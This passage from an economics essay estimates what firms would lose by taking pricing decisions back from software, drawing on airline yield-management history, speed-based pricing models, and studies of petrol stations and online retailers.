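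A loss-making airline that spends a transition cost *T* out of cash reserves *C* and then loses *L* a year can keep going for (*C* − *T*)/*L* years. If the weaker airline had £10 million in reserve and spent £3 million of it on hiring and training analysts, the remaining £7 million would last just under four years. That might be long enough for its analysts to improve or for its managers to find a better departure time. If it started with £4 million, it would last about seven months.

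A shop's costs are different. If the owner of the kettle shop loses a £30 kettle sale, she avoids paying the £20 wholesale price, so her profit falls by £10. But if she sells the kettle for £27 because she priced it badly, her profit falls by the full £3. An assessor who has only a revenue figure for a shop needs to know whether the loss came from lost sales or bad pricing.

### When firms would gain by stopping together

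The forgone benefit is positive in every airline case so far, which means the airlines earn more when they all delegate than when none do. Withdrawing together would therefore lower their earnings, though by less than withdrawing alone would.

The forgone benefit can also be negative. Suppose the kettle shop earns £500,000 when all the shops use pricing software, £520,000 when none do and £400,000 when it alone prices by hand. Withdrawing alone still costs £100,000, but the forgone benefit is now −£20,000 and the competitive penalty is £120,000. If the other shops are in the same position, adoption was an arms race, as some economists have argued of high-frequency trading. Each firm adopted the software because its rivals had it or might get it, and all of them would earn more if they gave it up together. The owner would lose the same £100,000 by acting alone in both versions of the example,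 so she cannot tell from that loss which kind of market she is in.

*Assessing Predation in Airline Markets with Low-Fare Competition* (Gorin and Belobaba, 2005) found a case like this for one airline. In a later version of the simulator, an established airline with three non-stop flights a day faced a low-fare newcomer flying at the same times. The established airline charged $261 for an unrestricted ticket, and the newcomer charged $135. The established airline matched only the newcomer's cheapest fare.

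The established airline earned more when no airline used yield management software than when all of them did. Yet it would have earned significantly less by dropping the software while the newcomer kept it. Business travellers preferred the newcomer's $135 ticket, and the software allowed the newcomer to hold seats for them until they booked. If the newcomer had enough seats, it took nearly all the business travellers and left the established airline with passengers on low fares.

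This is an arms race only for the established airline. If both airlines withdrew, the newcomer would lose the tool that wins it business travellers, so it might well refuse. An assessor has to calculate separately what each firm would give up before concluding that they would all gain by stopping.

Research on newer software shows how a small benefit might turn into a loss. Yield management has traditionally chosen from a fixed list of fares, whereas "continuous pricing" lets an airline quote any fare within a range. Papen's 2020 thesis, *Competitive impacts of continuous pricing mechanisms in airline revenue management*, found that revenue rose by 1 to 2% when all airlines adopted continuous pricing, while the first to adopt might gain as much as 10 to 15%. Part of that larger gain came from taking business travellers from competitors. *Continuous pricing algorithms for airline RM*, by Szymański,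 Belobaba and Papen, found a smaller gap in a 2021 simulation of a two-airline network. A sole adopter gained up to 2.0%, compared with up to 1.2% when both airlines adopted.

On these figures, airlines gain even when all of them adopt continuous pricing, so it is not an arms race. But Papen warned that airlines might repeatedly respond to one another's pricing, which could reduce revenue throughout the industry. If the reduction exceeded 1 or 2%, the airlines would be worse off than before any of them bought the software, and each might still be unwilling to give it up first.

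### What the calculation holds fixed

Wilson had to use a simulation because airlines guard their yield-management technology and its results. His simulation left out cancellations, no-shows, and overbooking. He expected that including them would lower the gains from the software, and he described his figures as an upper bound. The history of real airlines provides a separate check, including that of People Express, which competed without such software in the 1980s.

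Wilson also kept the fares fixed. This matters because fare restrictions can raise revenue without the software. An executive who won't stay over a Saturday night has to buy a more expensive ticket even from an airline that accepts every request. *Modelling the Performance of Revenue Management Systems in Different Competitive Environments* (Dar, 2006) simulated simpler fares with fewer restrictions and found that yield management raised revenue by about 19% over first come, first served, compared with 6% in earlier work. Simplifying fares after buying the software could therefore make withdrawal much more expensive.

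An airline that gave up its software could also change its fares or timetable. If the weaker airline moved its flight from 5 pm to 1 pm, its competitive penalty would fall from 4.8% of baseline revenue to 2.2%. *Airline revenue management with segmented continuous pricing* (Long and Belobaba, 2023) tested a change of fares in a simulated network of four airlines. One airline adopted software that quoted different prices to business and leisure travellers, with no restrictions on the tickets. Its revenue rose by 16.8%, and its three rivals lost between about 1% and 4%.

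The rivals then dropped restrictions such as the Saturday night stay, while keeping their advance-booking rules and their older software. All three recovered their losses, and the adopter ended up 17.2% below its starting point. Long and Belobaba cautioned that both the gain and the reaction could be too large, because they had chosen the software's estimates of what passengers would pay instead of deriving them from booking records. The rivals were also still using yield management, so the result doesn't show that people could have done as well, but it does suggest that an airline can reduce a competitive penalty by changing what it sells. An assessor who assumes that the airline changes nothing will overestimate the cost of withdrawal.

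The calculation of *MD* also assumes that rivals keep delegating after one firm stops. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices, and many did so at first. Those who kept setting prices by hand often undercut the algorithm's users, even though undercutting was unprofitable. The users' profits fell, which discouraged others from adopting the algorithm, and its use declined over time. If rivals behaved like this in a real market, a firm that withdrew alone might bear the full competitive penalty only until some of them also withdrew.

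## Checking the calculation against airline history

Wilson's simulated airlines keep their fares the same whatever their rivals do, while real airlines start price wars and buy one another. Two episodes from US airline history help check his figures. In the 1980s, People Express competed without yield management software against rivals that had it. In 1992, American Airlines, which had the software, tried to replace its complicated fares with four simple ones. Neither airline switched the software off, so both episodes are only indirect evidence about withdrawal.

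### How an airline decides whether to sell a seat

In the early 1970s some airlines began selling discount tickets in the same cabin as full-fare ones. The British airline BOAC charged less to passengers who booked at least twenty-one days ahead. This could earn money from seats that would otherwise have flown empty, but BOAC then had to decide how many seats to hold back for late passengers who would pay the full fare. If it held back too few, it would turn some of those passengers away, and if it held back too many, the plane would leave with empty seats. *Revenue Management*, a 1999 survey of the research by McGill and van Ryzin, explains that no fixed percentage would have suited every flight, because booking patterns varied with fares, seasons, days of the week and times of day.

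In 1972 Ken Littlewood, a BOAC employee, proposed a rule that applies the comparison in Wilson's one-seat example to every seat on the plane. Let *d* be the discount fare, *f* the full fare, and *P*(*n*) the probability that at least *n* full-fare passengers will want seats. The airline should then hold back the *n*th seat if

*P*(*n*) × *f* > *d*.

Suppose a plane has 100 seats, the full fare is £300 and the discount fare is £120. A seat is worth holding back if the chance of selling it at the full fare is above 40% (120 divided by 300). The airline estimates from past bookings that the chance of at least 20 full-fare passengers is 62%, of at least 24 is 42%, and of at least 25 is 38%. The twentieth seat it holds back is worth £186 on average, the twenty-fourth £126 and the twenty-fifth £114. So it holds back 24 seats and sells up to 76 at the discount.

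The number of seats to hold back depends on the gap between the fares as well as on the forecast. If the airline cut its full fare to £200, it would need a 60% chance of selling a seat at that fare to justify holding it back, and it would hold back only about 20. Each of those seats would also earn less, so the airline would gain less from getting the number right.

A clerk with good records could do this sum for one flight, but software makes it possible to do it for a whole airline. McGill and van Ryzin mention a system built for United, Lufthansa and SAS that covered 4,000 flights and 350,000 passenger itineraries a day. Speed matters less. A large reservation system had to answer about 5,000 requests a second at peak times, but no system worked out the value of each request as it arrived. The software set limits in advance, and the reservation system only checked whether a fare was still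 open. If an analyst set a limit by hand on Monday, the reservation system could apply it just as quickly for the rest of the week.

### American's system and what it earned

American Airlines began research on managing its seats in the early 1960s. The full problem was too large to solve at once, because a passenger who changes planes takes a seat on two flights and may displace other passengers from both. *Yield Management at American Airlines*, published in 1992, describes how the company divided the problem into three smaller ones and then combined the answers.

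Overbooking means selling more tickets than there are seats, because some passengers cancel or don't turn up. Discount allocation means deciding how many seats to sell at each reduced fare, which is Littlewood's problem with more than two fares. Traffic management means choosing between passengers on different journeys. For example, one passenger might offer $200 to fly from Dallas to New York, while another offers $350 to fly to New York from Austin, changing planes in Dallas. The second passenger is worth more if the flight from Austin has room, but perhaps not if she would take a seat on that flight from someone paying $180.

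American estimated that the system had earned it $1.4 billion over three years and expected it to earn more than $500 million a year in future. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, Robert Crandall, who ran the airline, called yield management the most important technical development in transportation management since deregulation. American had some reason to rate its own system highly, and it later spun off Sabre, the unit that built the system. By 2012, Sabre had 400 airlines as clients.

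Even if the estimate is accurate, it probably overstates the withdrawal cost, since staff who took these decisions back would probably keep some of the gain. Like the early studies of single airlines, it also can't be divided into a forgone benefit and a competitive penalty.

### People Express and American's discount fares

People Express began flying from Newark, New Jersey, on 30 April 1981 with three Boeing 737s. The United States had deregulated its airlines in 1978, and People Express sold tickets for as little as $19, charging extra for coffee and checked bags. By mid-1986 it had 117 jets and was the country's fifth-largest airline.

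On 17 January 1985 American introduced its Ultimate Super Saver fares. They cut the price of a ticket from Chicago to Los Angeles from $403 to $109, according to The Flying Moose's *How American Airlines weaponised data*. Yield management let American sell a limited number of seats at $109 and keep others for business travellers at higher fares. View from the Wing's *Doug Parker Gives An Airline Pricing Masterclass* describes this as running a low-fare airline on the same aircraft as a high-fare one. In an article on yield management, Donovan quotes Donald Burr, who founded and ran People Express, as saying that if his airline did not invent a way to deal with it, "we're history".

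In the autumn of 1985 People Express bought Denver-based Frontier Airlines for $305 million. In the first half of 1986 it lost an estimated $103 million, compared with $5.7 million a year earlier, as Time's *Air Pocket in the Revolution* (1986) reported. Frontier closed and filed for bankruptcy that August. Texas Air, which owned Continental Airlines, then bought People Express and merged it into Continental. People Express stopped flying in February 1987.

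Burr blamed American's fares. In a remark quoted by MIT OpenCourseWare, he said People Express had been "profitable from the day we started until American came at us", and then began losing $50 million a month. The figures from the time support him only in part. A loss of $103 million in six months averages about $17 million a month. The airline had also lost $14.2 million on its operations in the last quarter of 1984, before American introduced the new fares, according to the company history *People Express Airlines, Inc*. It returned to profit in the second quarter of 1985, when those fares were already several months old. It still lost money over the first half of that year, so its first quarter must have been bad, which fits Burr's account. But the airline recovered within months, so the January fares alone can't explain its collapse a year later.

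The purchase of Frontier explains more of the loss. Frontier lost $10 million a month for nearly nine months, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The people at People Express say 'bye to a dream*. At that rate, it would account for about $60 million of the $103 million. Frontier had been a conventional full-service airline, competing in Denver against United and Continental. People Express cut the service and drove away Frontier's regular customers, then restored it after competitors had responded with their own discounts. The company might have avoided financial trouble without this purchase, according to Time. But the other $43 million is far more than People Express had lost a year earlier, so its original business was probably getting worse too.

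Until 1983 People Express flew 22 planes, mostly to smaller eastern cities where it had little competition. It then bought 50 more from the failed airline Braniff and moved into the big cities that United, American and Delta dominated. Taylor argued in *The Rise and Fall of People Express* that these airlines would match any fare it offered, so it had to compete with their reservation systems, their ticketing agreements with other airlines and, most damagingly, their frequent-flier schemes. Its service was also poor, with passengers complaining of delays, lost luggage and oversold flights. Most business travellers who could fly United for the same price did so.

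Some of these explanations overlap with yield management. An airline can match a $99 fare at much lower cost if it limits how many seats it sells at that price, and it needs a good reservation system to enforce the limit. Oversold flights partly result from poor overbooking decisions, and overbooking was one of the three problems that American used its software to manage. Yield management therefore probably contributed to the failure of People Express, though it is hard to say how much.

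In Wilson's simulation, the weaker airline lost 4.8% of its revenue when only its rival had the software. People Express had revenue of nearly $1 billion in 1985, so a similar loss would have cost it roughly $48 million a year. That is less than a quarter of the rate at which it was losing money in early 1986. American's fare cuts would have added to that loss. United and TWA, both much larger than People Express, also lost money in the first quarter of 1986, $103 million and $170 million respectively.

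People Express never had yield management, so its failure shows at most the harm of not adopting it. An airline that gave it up after using it would still have analysts who knew its routes, as well as business customers, whom People Express had never served. It might also have higher costs, which it could cover only by charging those customers high fares.

### American's four fares

American's 1992 attempt to simplify its fares is a closer test, because American had the software and the people who ran it. By then its reservation system held 500,000 fares. Business travellers, who could rarely book early or stay over a Saturday night, complained that they paid several times as much as the person in the next seat.

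On 9 April American announced Value Pricing, a plan to sell a first-class fare, a coach fare available until departure, and two discount fares for passengers who booked seven or twenty-one days ahead. The plan cut the unrestricted coach fare by at least 38% and abolished special discounts for large companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *American Airlines Unveils Radical Plan to Cut Fares* (1992), it would leave only 70,000 fares in the system and free about 600 employees for other work, saving $25 million a year. Seven other airlines, including United and Delta, adopted most of the new structure almost at once.

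American expected to lose about $100 million in the second quarter and then to gain $300 million to $350 million a year. Crandall thought the lower coach fares would bring back business travellers, especially from small companies that had cut their travel. Each airline had added special prices to win passengers from the others. If Crandall was right, the resulting complicated fares had hurt them all by driving away their best customers.

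American probably went on controlling how many seats it sold at each price under Value Pricing. The Los Angeles Times' *Suit Accuses American of Illegal Pricing* reported that the plan limited the number of discount tickets, and airlines use yield management to decide how many to sell. Discount passengers also still had to stay over a Saturday night. Value Pricing therefore changed the fares that the software worked with, but it did not give people back the decision about how many seats to sell at each fare.

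The change may still have made the software less valuable. Between Los Angeles and New York, the unrestricted round-trip fare fell from $1,504 to $920, while the fare for booking twenty-one days ahead fell from $549 to $460. If those had been the only two fares, American would have followed Littlewood's rule by holding a seat back when the chance of selling it at the full fare was at least 37% before the change and 50% after it.

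Within days, TWA, which was under bankruptcy protection and needed cash, announced deeper cuts. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Air Fares Aimed at Cutting Confusion* noted that American had tried several times before to reform its fares, and that airlines in financial trouble had defeated those attempts by starting price wars. In Time's interview *This Industry Is Always in the Grip of Its Dumbest Competitors*, Crandall called the new structure permanent but said American had "no choice but to match" any lower fare. He explained that travel agents could see every airline's prices on one screen, so an airline that charged more for the same journey lost the sale.

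In late May Northwest offered a free ticket to any adult travelling with a child. The next day American halved its advance-purchase fares for the summer, which cut the cheapest round trip between Los Angeles and New York to $200, and most of the major airlines followed. American insisted that the four fares had survived and that this was only a sale. The Los Angeles Times' *American Air's Half-Price Sale Spurs Fare War* reported that some analysts thought the system was already collapsing. The article described the supply of half-price tickets as limited, which suggests that American was still controlling seats during the price war.

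The Los Angeles Times' *American May Drop 'Value Pricing'* reported in September that Crandall had hinted for the first time that competition might force him to end the plan. American abandoned it that autumn. By then Continental and Northwest had sued American, claiming that it had cut its prices to bankrupt them. A jury cleared American in August 1993 after deliberating for less than three hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury Acquits American in Air Price War* (1993).

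American, the country's largest airline, wanted simple fares and had every right to keep them. It gave them up because of what its rivals did, much as the argument from competition would predict. But the rivals defeated the plan by cutting prices, which an airline can do without software. Nobody reported the effect seen in Wilson's simulation, where rivals' software cost an airline money by sending it low-fare passengers.

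The plan also came at a bad time. A recession and the Gulf War had reduced travel, and US airlines had lost more than $6 billion since the summer of 1990. Morrison (1996) found that fare wars had substantially reduced the industry's profits, particularly from 1990 onwards. The plan depended on rivals' restraint, and it might have lasted longer if fewer of them had been bankrupt.

Continental and Northwest also objected to the simplicity of American's fares. They alleged that with only four fares, American could easily see which rivals had departed from its prices and then punish them, according to Kent's (1993) pre-trial ruling in *Continental Airlines, Inc. v. American Airlines, Inc*. The jury did not accept that American had meant to monopolise the market. Still, the allegation points to a difficulty for airlines that might want to simplify together, because fares that passengers can compare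 easily are also easier for competitors to police.

### Airlines that succeeded with simple fares

Southwest Airlines has always sold few types of fare. It made a profit of $7.1 million in the first quarter of 1986, when most large US airlines were losing money, and the price war of 1992 had little effect on it. Crandall called it the most successful airline of the previous twenty years and said it sold "an entirely different product", with no reserved seats, no galleys and no transfer of bags to other airlines. Southwest also faced less direct competition than many of its rivals. By 2005 it carried over 70% of the passengers in its 100 largest markets, according to an analysis cited in Aviation Strategy's *SimpliFares* (2005).

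An airline can therefore do well with simple fares if its costs are low and few rivals fly the same routes. But Southwest's success is weaker evidence that an airline can do well without software, because even an airline with four fares has to decide how many of the cheapest tickets to sell, and low-cost airlines now have departments that do this.

America West simplified its fares alone in March 2002, offering last-minute tickets at 40 to 70% less than its competitors charged. It gained revenue and market share. Aviation Strategy attributes this to the airline's small size and limited network, which led larger rivals to match its fares on only some routes. America West also carried mainly leisure travellers, so it had little business revenue to lose. American had been too large for the others to ignore, and it carried more passengers who paid the full fares it was cutting.

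Delta simplified its fares nationwide in January 2005. Its SimpliFares programme had six types of economy fare, halved some last-minute fares, capped one-way tickets at $499 in economy and $599 in first class, and abolished the Saturday-night stay requirement. A test in Cincinnati the previous year had raised traffic by 30%. Paul Matsen, Delta's marketing chief, said that American's plan had failed partly because it was meant as a solution for the whole industry, according to Business Travel News' *Delta Fare Reform Effort Could Render Many Corp Programs Moot*. Delta designed its own plan for the East Coast, where low-cost airlines had already forced prices down on many of its routes.

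Delta's total revenue did not fall in 2005, although analysts had expected it to lose as much as $1 billion in the short term and the industry to lose $2 billion to $3 billion that year. Delta's annual report for 2005 recorded a 6% rise in both passenger revenue and traffic, so its revenue for each mile a passenger flew stayed about the same. Delta reported that this figure was 7.7% higher in the last quarter than a year earlier.

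These figures don't show that simple fares paid for themselves. Large airlines were cutting their domestic flights, which tends to push fares up, and Delta and American each raised their price caps by $100 during the year because fuel had become expensive. Delta might have earned more with its old fares. Scott Nason, who ran revenue management at American, said it was unclear whether his airline would have earned more with its old fares, but that the change had "hurt us less than we feared".

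American had matched most of the cuts, but with a cap of $699 instead of $499. According to AviationPros' *Shift in Business Airfares Helped American Airlines*, American's executives worried that a lower cap would sell out some flights well before departure and send business customers who booked late to other airlines. They were applying the reasoning behind Littlewood's rule to setting a fare. When the top fare is lower, more people buy it early and fewer seats remain for those who would have paid more.

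The new fares alone do not explain why Delta filed for bankruptcy on 14 September 2005. The company's fuel bill had risen by $1.3 billion that year, more than the largest revenue loss that analysts had forecast from SimpliFares. Delta also blamed other costs, low fares across the industry and credit card processors that had begun holding back its cash. According to Skift, Delta gradually undid the main benefits of the simpler fares during the restructuring that followed. Its previous annual report had said that SimpliFares had "permanently changed" its pricing. Crandall had also called his plan permanent, so an assessor should give little weight to such promises.

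Delta's simplest fare structure still had lower fares for passengers who booked three, seven or fourteen days ahead, so a person or a computer had to decide how many discounted tickets to sell. Dropping the Saturday-night rule may have made that decision more important, as removing restrictions did in Dar's simulations.

### How much people still decide

Airlines have handed less of their pricing over to software than the phrase "algorithmic pricing" suggests. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, studied a large US airline that gave them access to its bookings, forecasts and pricing system's code. Their data covered 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes over two years.

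Three groups of people fed decisions into the system. Network planners chose the routes, the number of flights and the size of the planes. A pricing department set the fares and their restrictions. A revenue management department forecast demand for each flight, and its analysts adjusted the forecasts as bookings came in. The software then decided how many of the remaining seats the airline could sell at each fare, but it could not create new fares.

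Unlike the kettle shop's program, the airline's software also didn't use rivals' prices. Staff in the pricing department collected competitors' fares and decided how to respond. The software treated each flight separately, leaving out the possibility that a passenger who found one flight too expensive might choose another.

The analysts often corrected the software indirectly. The airline estimated that many fares on the menu were so low that raising them would have increased revenue, even after losing some passengers. The revenue management department could not change the menu, so it inflated its demand forecasts, which made the software close the cheap fares earlier. Other systems allow more direct control. Cleophas (2022) notes in *Decision biases in revenue management revisited* that analysts can generally override both the forecasts that go into such systems and the offers that come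 out.

Hortaçsu and colleagues tested whether either department could have done better by changing its own decisions alone. They removed the fares that looked too low and, separately, changed how much the analysts inflated their forecasts. Neither change was profitable, and large changes in a department's inputs to the system sometimes had little effect on revenue. An airline that stopped one of these human adjustments, or added another, might therefore learn very little about the value of the whole arrangement.

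They also compared the airline's results with those of an ideal system that would set the best price at every moment. On the routes where they could calculate this, none of which had a competing airline, the ideal system would have earned about 14% more. So people taking over from the software would have to match a rough method that they already help correct, which is easier than matching a perfect one. If airlines came close to the ideal system, taking pricing back from the software would cost them more than it would now.

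Hortaçsu and colleagues found from job advertisements that all the major US airlines, including low-cost ones, divide the work this way, with separate pricing and revenue management departments, and that hotels, cruise lines and car rental companies have a similar structure. If such a firm ended the delegation, it would take back one decision, how many units to sell at each price, and its staff would carry on with the rest.

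That one decision is still a lot of work. The study covers about 410 flights a day, and airlines often open bookings 300 days ahead, so roughly 123,000 flights would be on sale at any time. A team of 100 analysts would have more than 1,200 flights each, with several fares on every flight. They could set limits by hand for the flights they expected to fill and use standard limits for the others. The airline's losses would then depend largely on how many flights filled unexpectedly and how soon an analyst noticed.

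## Measuring the penalty for setting prices by hand

Airline software sets its limits in advance and doesn't need to track rivals' prices hour by hour. The kettle shop's program is mainly for reacting to rivals' prices, so an owner who gave it up would chiefly lose the ability to respond quickly. Research on online shops and petrol stations suggests that slow firms earn less than their fast rivals. That gap doesn't measure the withdrawal cost, because a slow firm can earn less than its rival and still earn as much as it did when it was fast.

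### Five retailers that reprice at different speeds

For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019), Brown and MacKay recorded hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine on the websites of Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They label the retailers A to E without revealing which is which. Retailers A and B could change a price within the hour. C changed prices once a day, in the early morning, and D and E changed them once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

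The slower retailers charged more for identical products. Compared with A, the fastest, B charged about 7% more, C about 10%, D 28% and E 33%.

A and B also reacted to the slow retailers. In the three days after D changed the price of a product, A changed its own price for that product 13% more often than in weeks when D left the price alone, and B did so 34% more often. The full reaction took two or three days, so a clerk with a list of D's Sunday changes could probably have kept pace on a few products. But A changed the prices of 37% of its products on an average day, and doing that by hand would require many clerks.

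These figures compare fast software with slow software, because D and E apparently ran a pricing program every Sunday. They also don't prove that being slow leads a retailer to charge more, because D and E may have had customers who rarely compared prices. Brown and MacKay compared packs that held different numbers of tablets in the same packaging and found that shipping costs explained little of the price gap.

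### Why the slower shop charges more and earns less

In Brown and MacKay's model, a difference in speed could produce these prices by itself. To adapt their simplest example, suppose two shops buy kettles at £20 each. If they charge the same price, each sells 100 a week. For every pound of difference between their prices, the cheaper shop sells ten more and the more expensive one sells ten fewer.

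If both shops set their prices once a week, at the same moment, each charges £30 and earns £1,000. Both would earn more if they both charged £32, but a shop whose rival charges £32 earns most by charging £31. The rival then earns most by charging £30.50, and the undercutting continues down to £30.

Now suppose one shop buys a program that lets it change its price in the middle of the week as well. The slow shop knows its rival can respond to the price it sets on Sunday, so a price cut will win it extra customers for only half the week. It will also lose fewer customers than before if it raises its price, because the fast shop will raise its own price too. The slow shop does best by charging £32, and the fast shop's best reply is £31. The slow shop sells 90 kettles at a margin of £12 and earns £1,080. The fast shop sells 110 at a margin of £11 and earns £1,210.

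Neither shop can improve on this. If the slow shop cut its price to £31, it would sell at a rate of 100 kettles a week until the fast shop dropped to £30.50, then 95. It would earn £1,072.50 over the week, slightly less than before. If the fast shop raised its price to £32, it would earn £1,200, again slightly less.

The slow shop earns less than its rival but £80 more than when the shops were equally fast, and customers pay for both shops' gains. The earnings gap widens if the fast shop can reprice instantly. The slow shop then charges £35 and earns £1,125, while the fast shop charges £32.50 and earns about £1,563.

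### When giving up speed raises a firm's profit

If the slow shop bought the same program, both would earn £1,000 again, because neither could respond to the other's price before the other changed it. In the identity, *DD* is £1,000, *MD* is £1,080 and *MM* is £1,000. The withdrawal cost is minus £80, so a shop would gain if it alone gave up its speed. Brown and MacKay calculate that a firm in this position would pay up to 8% of its profit to become slow, and that if both firms were slow, one would pay up to 21% to become fast. They conclude that competing firms have reason to choose different speeds.

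This result contradicts the premise that a firm loses profit when it returns a decision to people, but only under conditions that the kettle shop's owner would need to check. In the model, the slow shop picks the best possible price every Sunday, and demand never changes during the week. A real shop that set prices weekly would lose sales if it ran short of a popular kettle on Tuesday and couldn't raise the price. The model's customers are also somewhat loyal, so a shop that charges a pound more loses only a tenth of them. If they all bought from the cheapest shop, a fast rival could undercut the slow one by a penny and take every sale.

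The result also changes if programs follow fixed rules instead of choosing the best price at each moment. Suppose both shops have instant programs that set a margin of £10 plus a third of the rival's margin. Both prices settle at £35, and each shop earns £1,500. If one shop cut its price by £3, its rival's price would fall by £1 at once, and the shop that made the cut would earn only £1,440. Neither shop therefore has a reason to cut, even though £35 is the price they would charge if they colluded. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, studied a similar two-seller market and found that both sellers expect to earn more than they would under ordinary competition.

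If a shop gave up this kind of program and its rival then responded instantly to its weekly price, the shop would earn £1,125 a week, £375 less than if it had kept the program. If both shops withdrew, each would earn £1,000. The forgone benefit is £500 and the competitive penalty is minus £125, so a shop that withdraws earns more if its rival keeps the software. Brown and MacKay show that simple rules like these could support almost any pair of prices, so the owner can't tell from the theory alone which of the two examples is closer to her market.

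They also fitted a model to the prices and estimated market shares of the five medicine retailers. The differences in speed raised average prices by 5% and total profits by 10%, compared with a market in which all five set prices at the same moment. Consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, fell by 4%. Retailer A's profit was 22% higher, while D and E, the slowest, still gained about 4% each.

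These effects may be too large, because the model assumes that the fast retailers can respond before the slow ones have sold much. In the data, the response took two or three days out of seven. The comparison also changes every retailer's speed at once, so it doesn't show what A would lose if it alone became slow. The comparison does suggest that D and E could stay in business without matching A's speed.

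### How a fast rival can control a slow firm's price

In a later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) study a firm that reacts quickly and leaves its pricing rule unchanged for a long time. In their model, this firm can take nearly all of the gain. In their example, two identical firms with no costs would each charge 1 and earn 0.75 under ordinary competition. If they colluded, each would charge 2 and earn 1.

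The fast firm's program charges 1.93 as long as the slow firm charges 2.15. If the slow firm charges anything else, the program immediately switches to the price that then earns the fast firm the most. If the slow firm charged 1.14, its best alternative, the program would charge 1.05 and the slow firm would earn about 0.76. It earns about the same by charging 2.15, so it gains nothing by lowering its price. The fast firm earns 1.21, which is 61% more than under ordinary competition and more than its share of the profit from colluding.

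This works only if the fast firm leaves its rule alone. If its managers could rewrite the rule every day, they would be tempted to undercut the slow firm's high price, and the slow firm would stop charging it. But the slow firm doesn't need to know that the rule exists. Brown and MacKay also simulate a slow firm that tries different prices and moves towards those that earn more. A simpler rule can still lead it to charge 1.73.

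An owner who took pricing back from her own software could therefore have little real authority, because a rival's software would have determined which prices were worth charging. She would still earn slightly more than under ordinary competition. But if she and her rival had each been earning a profit of 1 through pricing rules that kept prices high, setting prices herself would cost her 24% of that profit.

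This example is extreme because the fast firm responds instantly and cares almost entirely about the long run. The firm's power falls as it gets slower or changes its rule more often. It also falls, though gradually, as rivals are added. With ten slow rivals, prices are still 18% higher than under ordinary competition.

### An Australian petrol retailer that lost its rivals' prices

A legal settlement in Australia came close to testing what happens when one firm can no longer react to prices as quickly as its rivals. The country's five major petrol retailers used to share their prices every 15 or 30 minutes through a company called Informed Sources. In 2014 the competition regulator sued, alleging that this helped them coordinate price rises. The case was settled in December 2015, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among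 oligopoly rivals*. One of the five left the platform and lost its rapid view of rivals' prices. Informed Sources then collected that retailer's prices by other means and passed them to the remaining four, so they could still react to its price changes.

Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that the retailer that left began changing its prices less often than its rivals. Its margin rose by 5.9 cents a litre and theirs by 3.4 cents, increases of roughly 50%. It lost a third of its market share, but its profit still rose by an estimated 4% because it earned more on each litre. Its rivals' profits rose by 38 to 77%.

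Brown and MacKay's model predicts this pattern, which fits only part of the selection version of the argument from competition. Customers did move to the faster firms, but the slower firm did not lose profit. It may have lost in other ways, since the profit estimate covers only fuel and petrol stations also sell coffee and snacks.

The retailer lost data, not pricing software, so its staff may have worked much as before. The profit figures also depend on a model of where drivers buy petrol, while the margins come directly from recorded prices. Two of the researchers had worked for the regulator on the case and a third for 7-Eleven, one of the retailers.

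### German petrol stations with and without the software

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of the software itself in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They studied petrol stations in Germany after self-learning pricing programs became widely available there in 2017. Germany publishes petrol prices, but no public record shows which stations bought the programs, so the researchers had to infer this from how each station's prices behaved.

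They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price in a day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four habits changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

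Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software just as its local market was improving. To address this, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's head office might subsidise the software for all its stations, whatever was happening in any one town. This let them estimate how much of the change in margins came from the software rather than from local conditions.

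Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted algorithmic pricing. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), written by two of the researchers, summarises the version of the study that the journal accepted. Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted, compared with those where none did.

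Other accounts give lower figures because they rely on a 2020 draft by Assad and her co-authors. The draft put the increases at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for two-station markets where both adopted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still uses those numbers.

Suppose two stations both use the software and one drops it. If the effect of adoption is reversible, the market's average margin would return to its level before either station adopted. With that level set at 100, the margin would fall from almost 140 to 100, a loss of nearly 29%. It would fall to the same level if both stations dropped the software, so the whole loss is forgone benefit and the competitive penalty is about zero. These figures are market averages, and the station that withdrew might do better or worse than its neighbour.

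In an invented example, a station that earns €420,000 a year above the wholesale cost of its fuel would fall back to about €300,000 if it gave up its pricing software. It survived on that amount before and presumably could again, unless its rent or debts have since risen. A landlord who noticed the extra profit might have raised the rent, in which case the station's old accounts would understate the difficulty of giving up the software. A station with no competitor nearby gained no margin from the software, so giving it up should not reduce its margin.

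The effect may not reverse as soon as stations go back to setting prices by hand. Once every station in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Managers who had learned from this that price cuts were unprofitable might keep prices high for some time.

Researchers also disagree about why margins rose. Clark and Ershov think the software may have learned to collude without the stations communicating, though they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms. They add that rivals buying from the same vendor could end up coordinating through it, as plaintiffs have alleged of rent-setting software. Brown and MacKay think fixed rules, like the ones that kept both kettle shops at £35, could also explain the higher margins. Whatever the cause, drivers pay the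 extra margin and would benefit if a station went back to setting prices by hand.

### Sellers on Amazon

Firms that price by hand are probably at the greatest disadvantage on online marketplaces. Many of these sites show shoppers only the cheapest offer for a product, in a space Amazon calls the Buy Box (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026, *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*). A seller who charges a penny more than the cheapest rival may therefore lose nearly all her sales.

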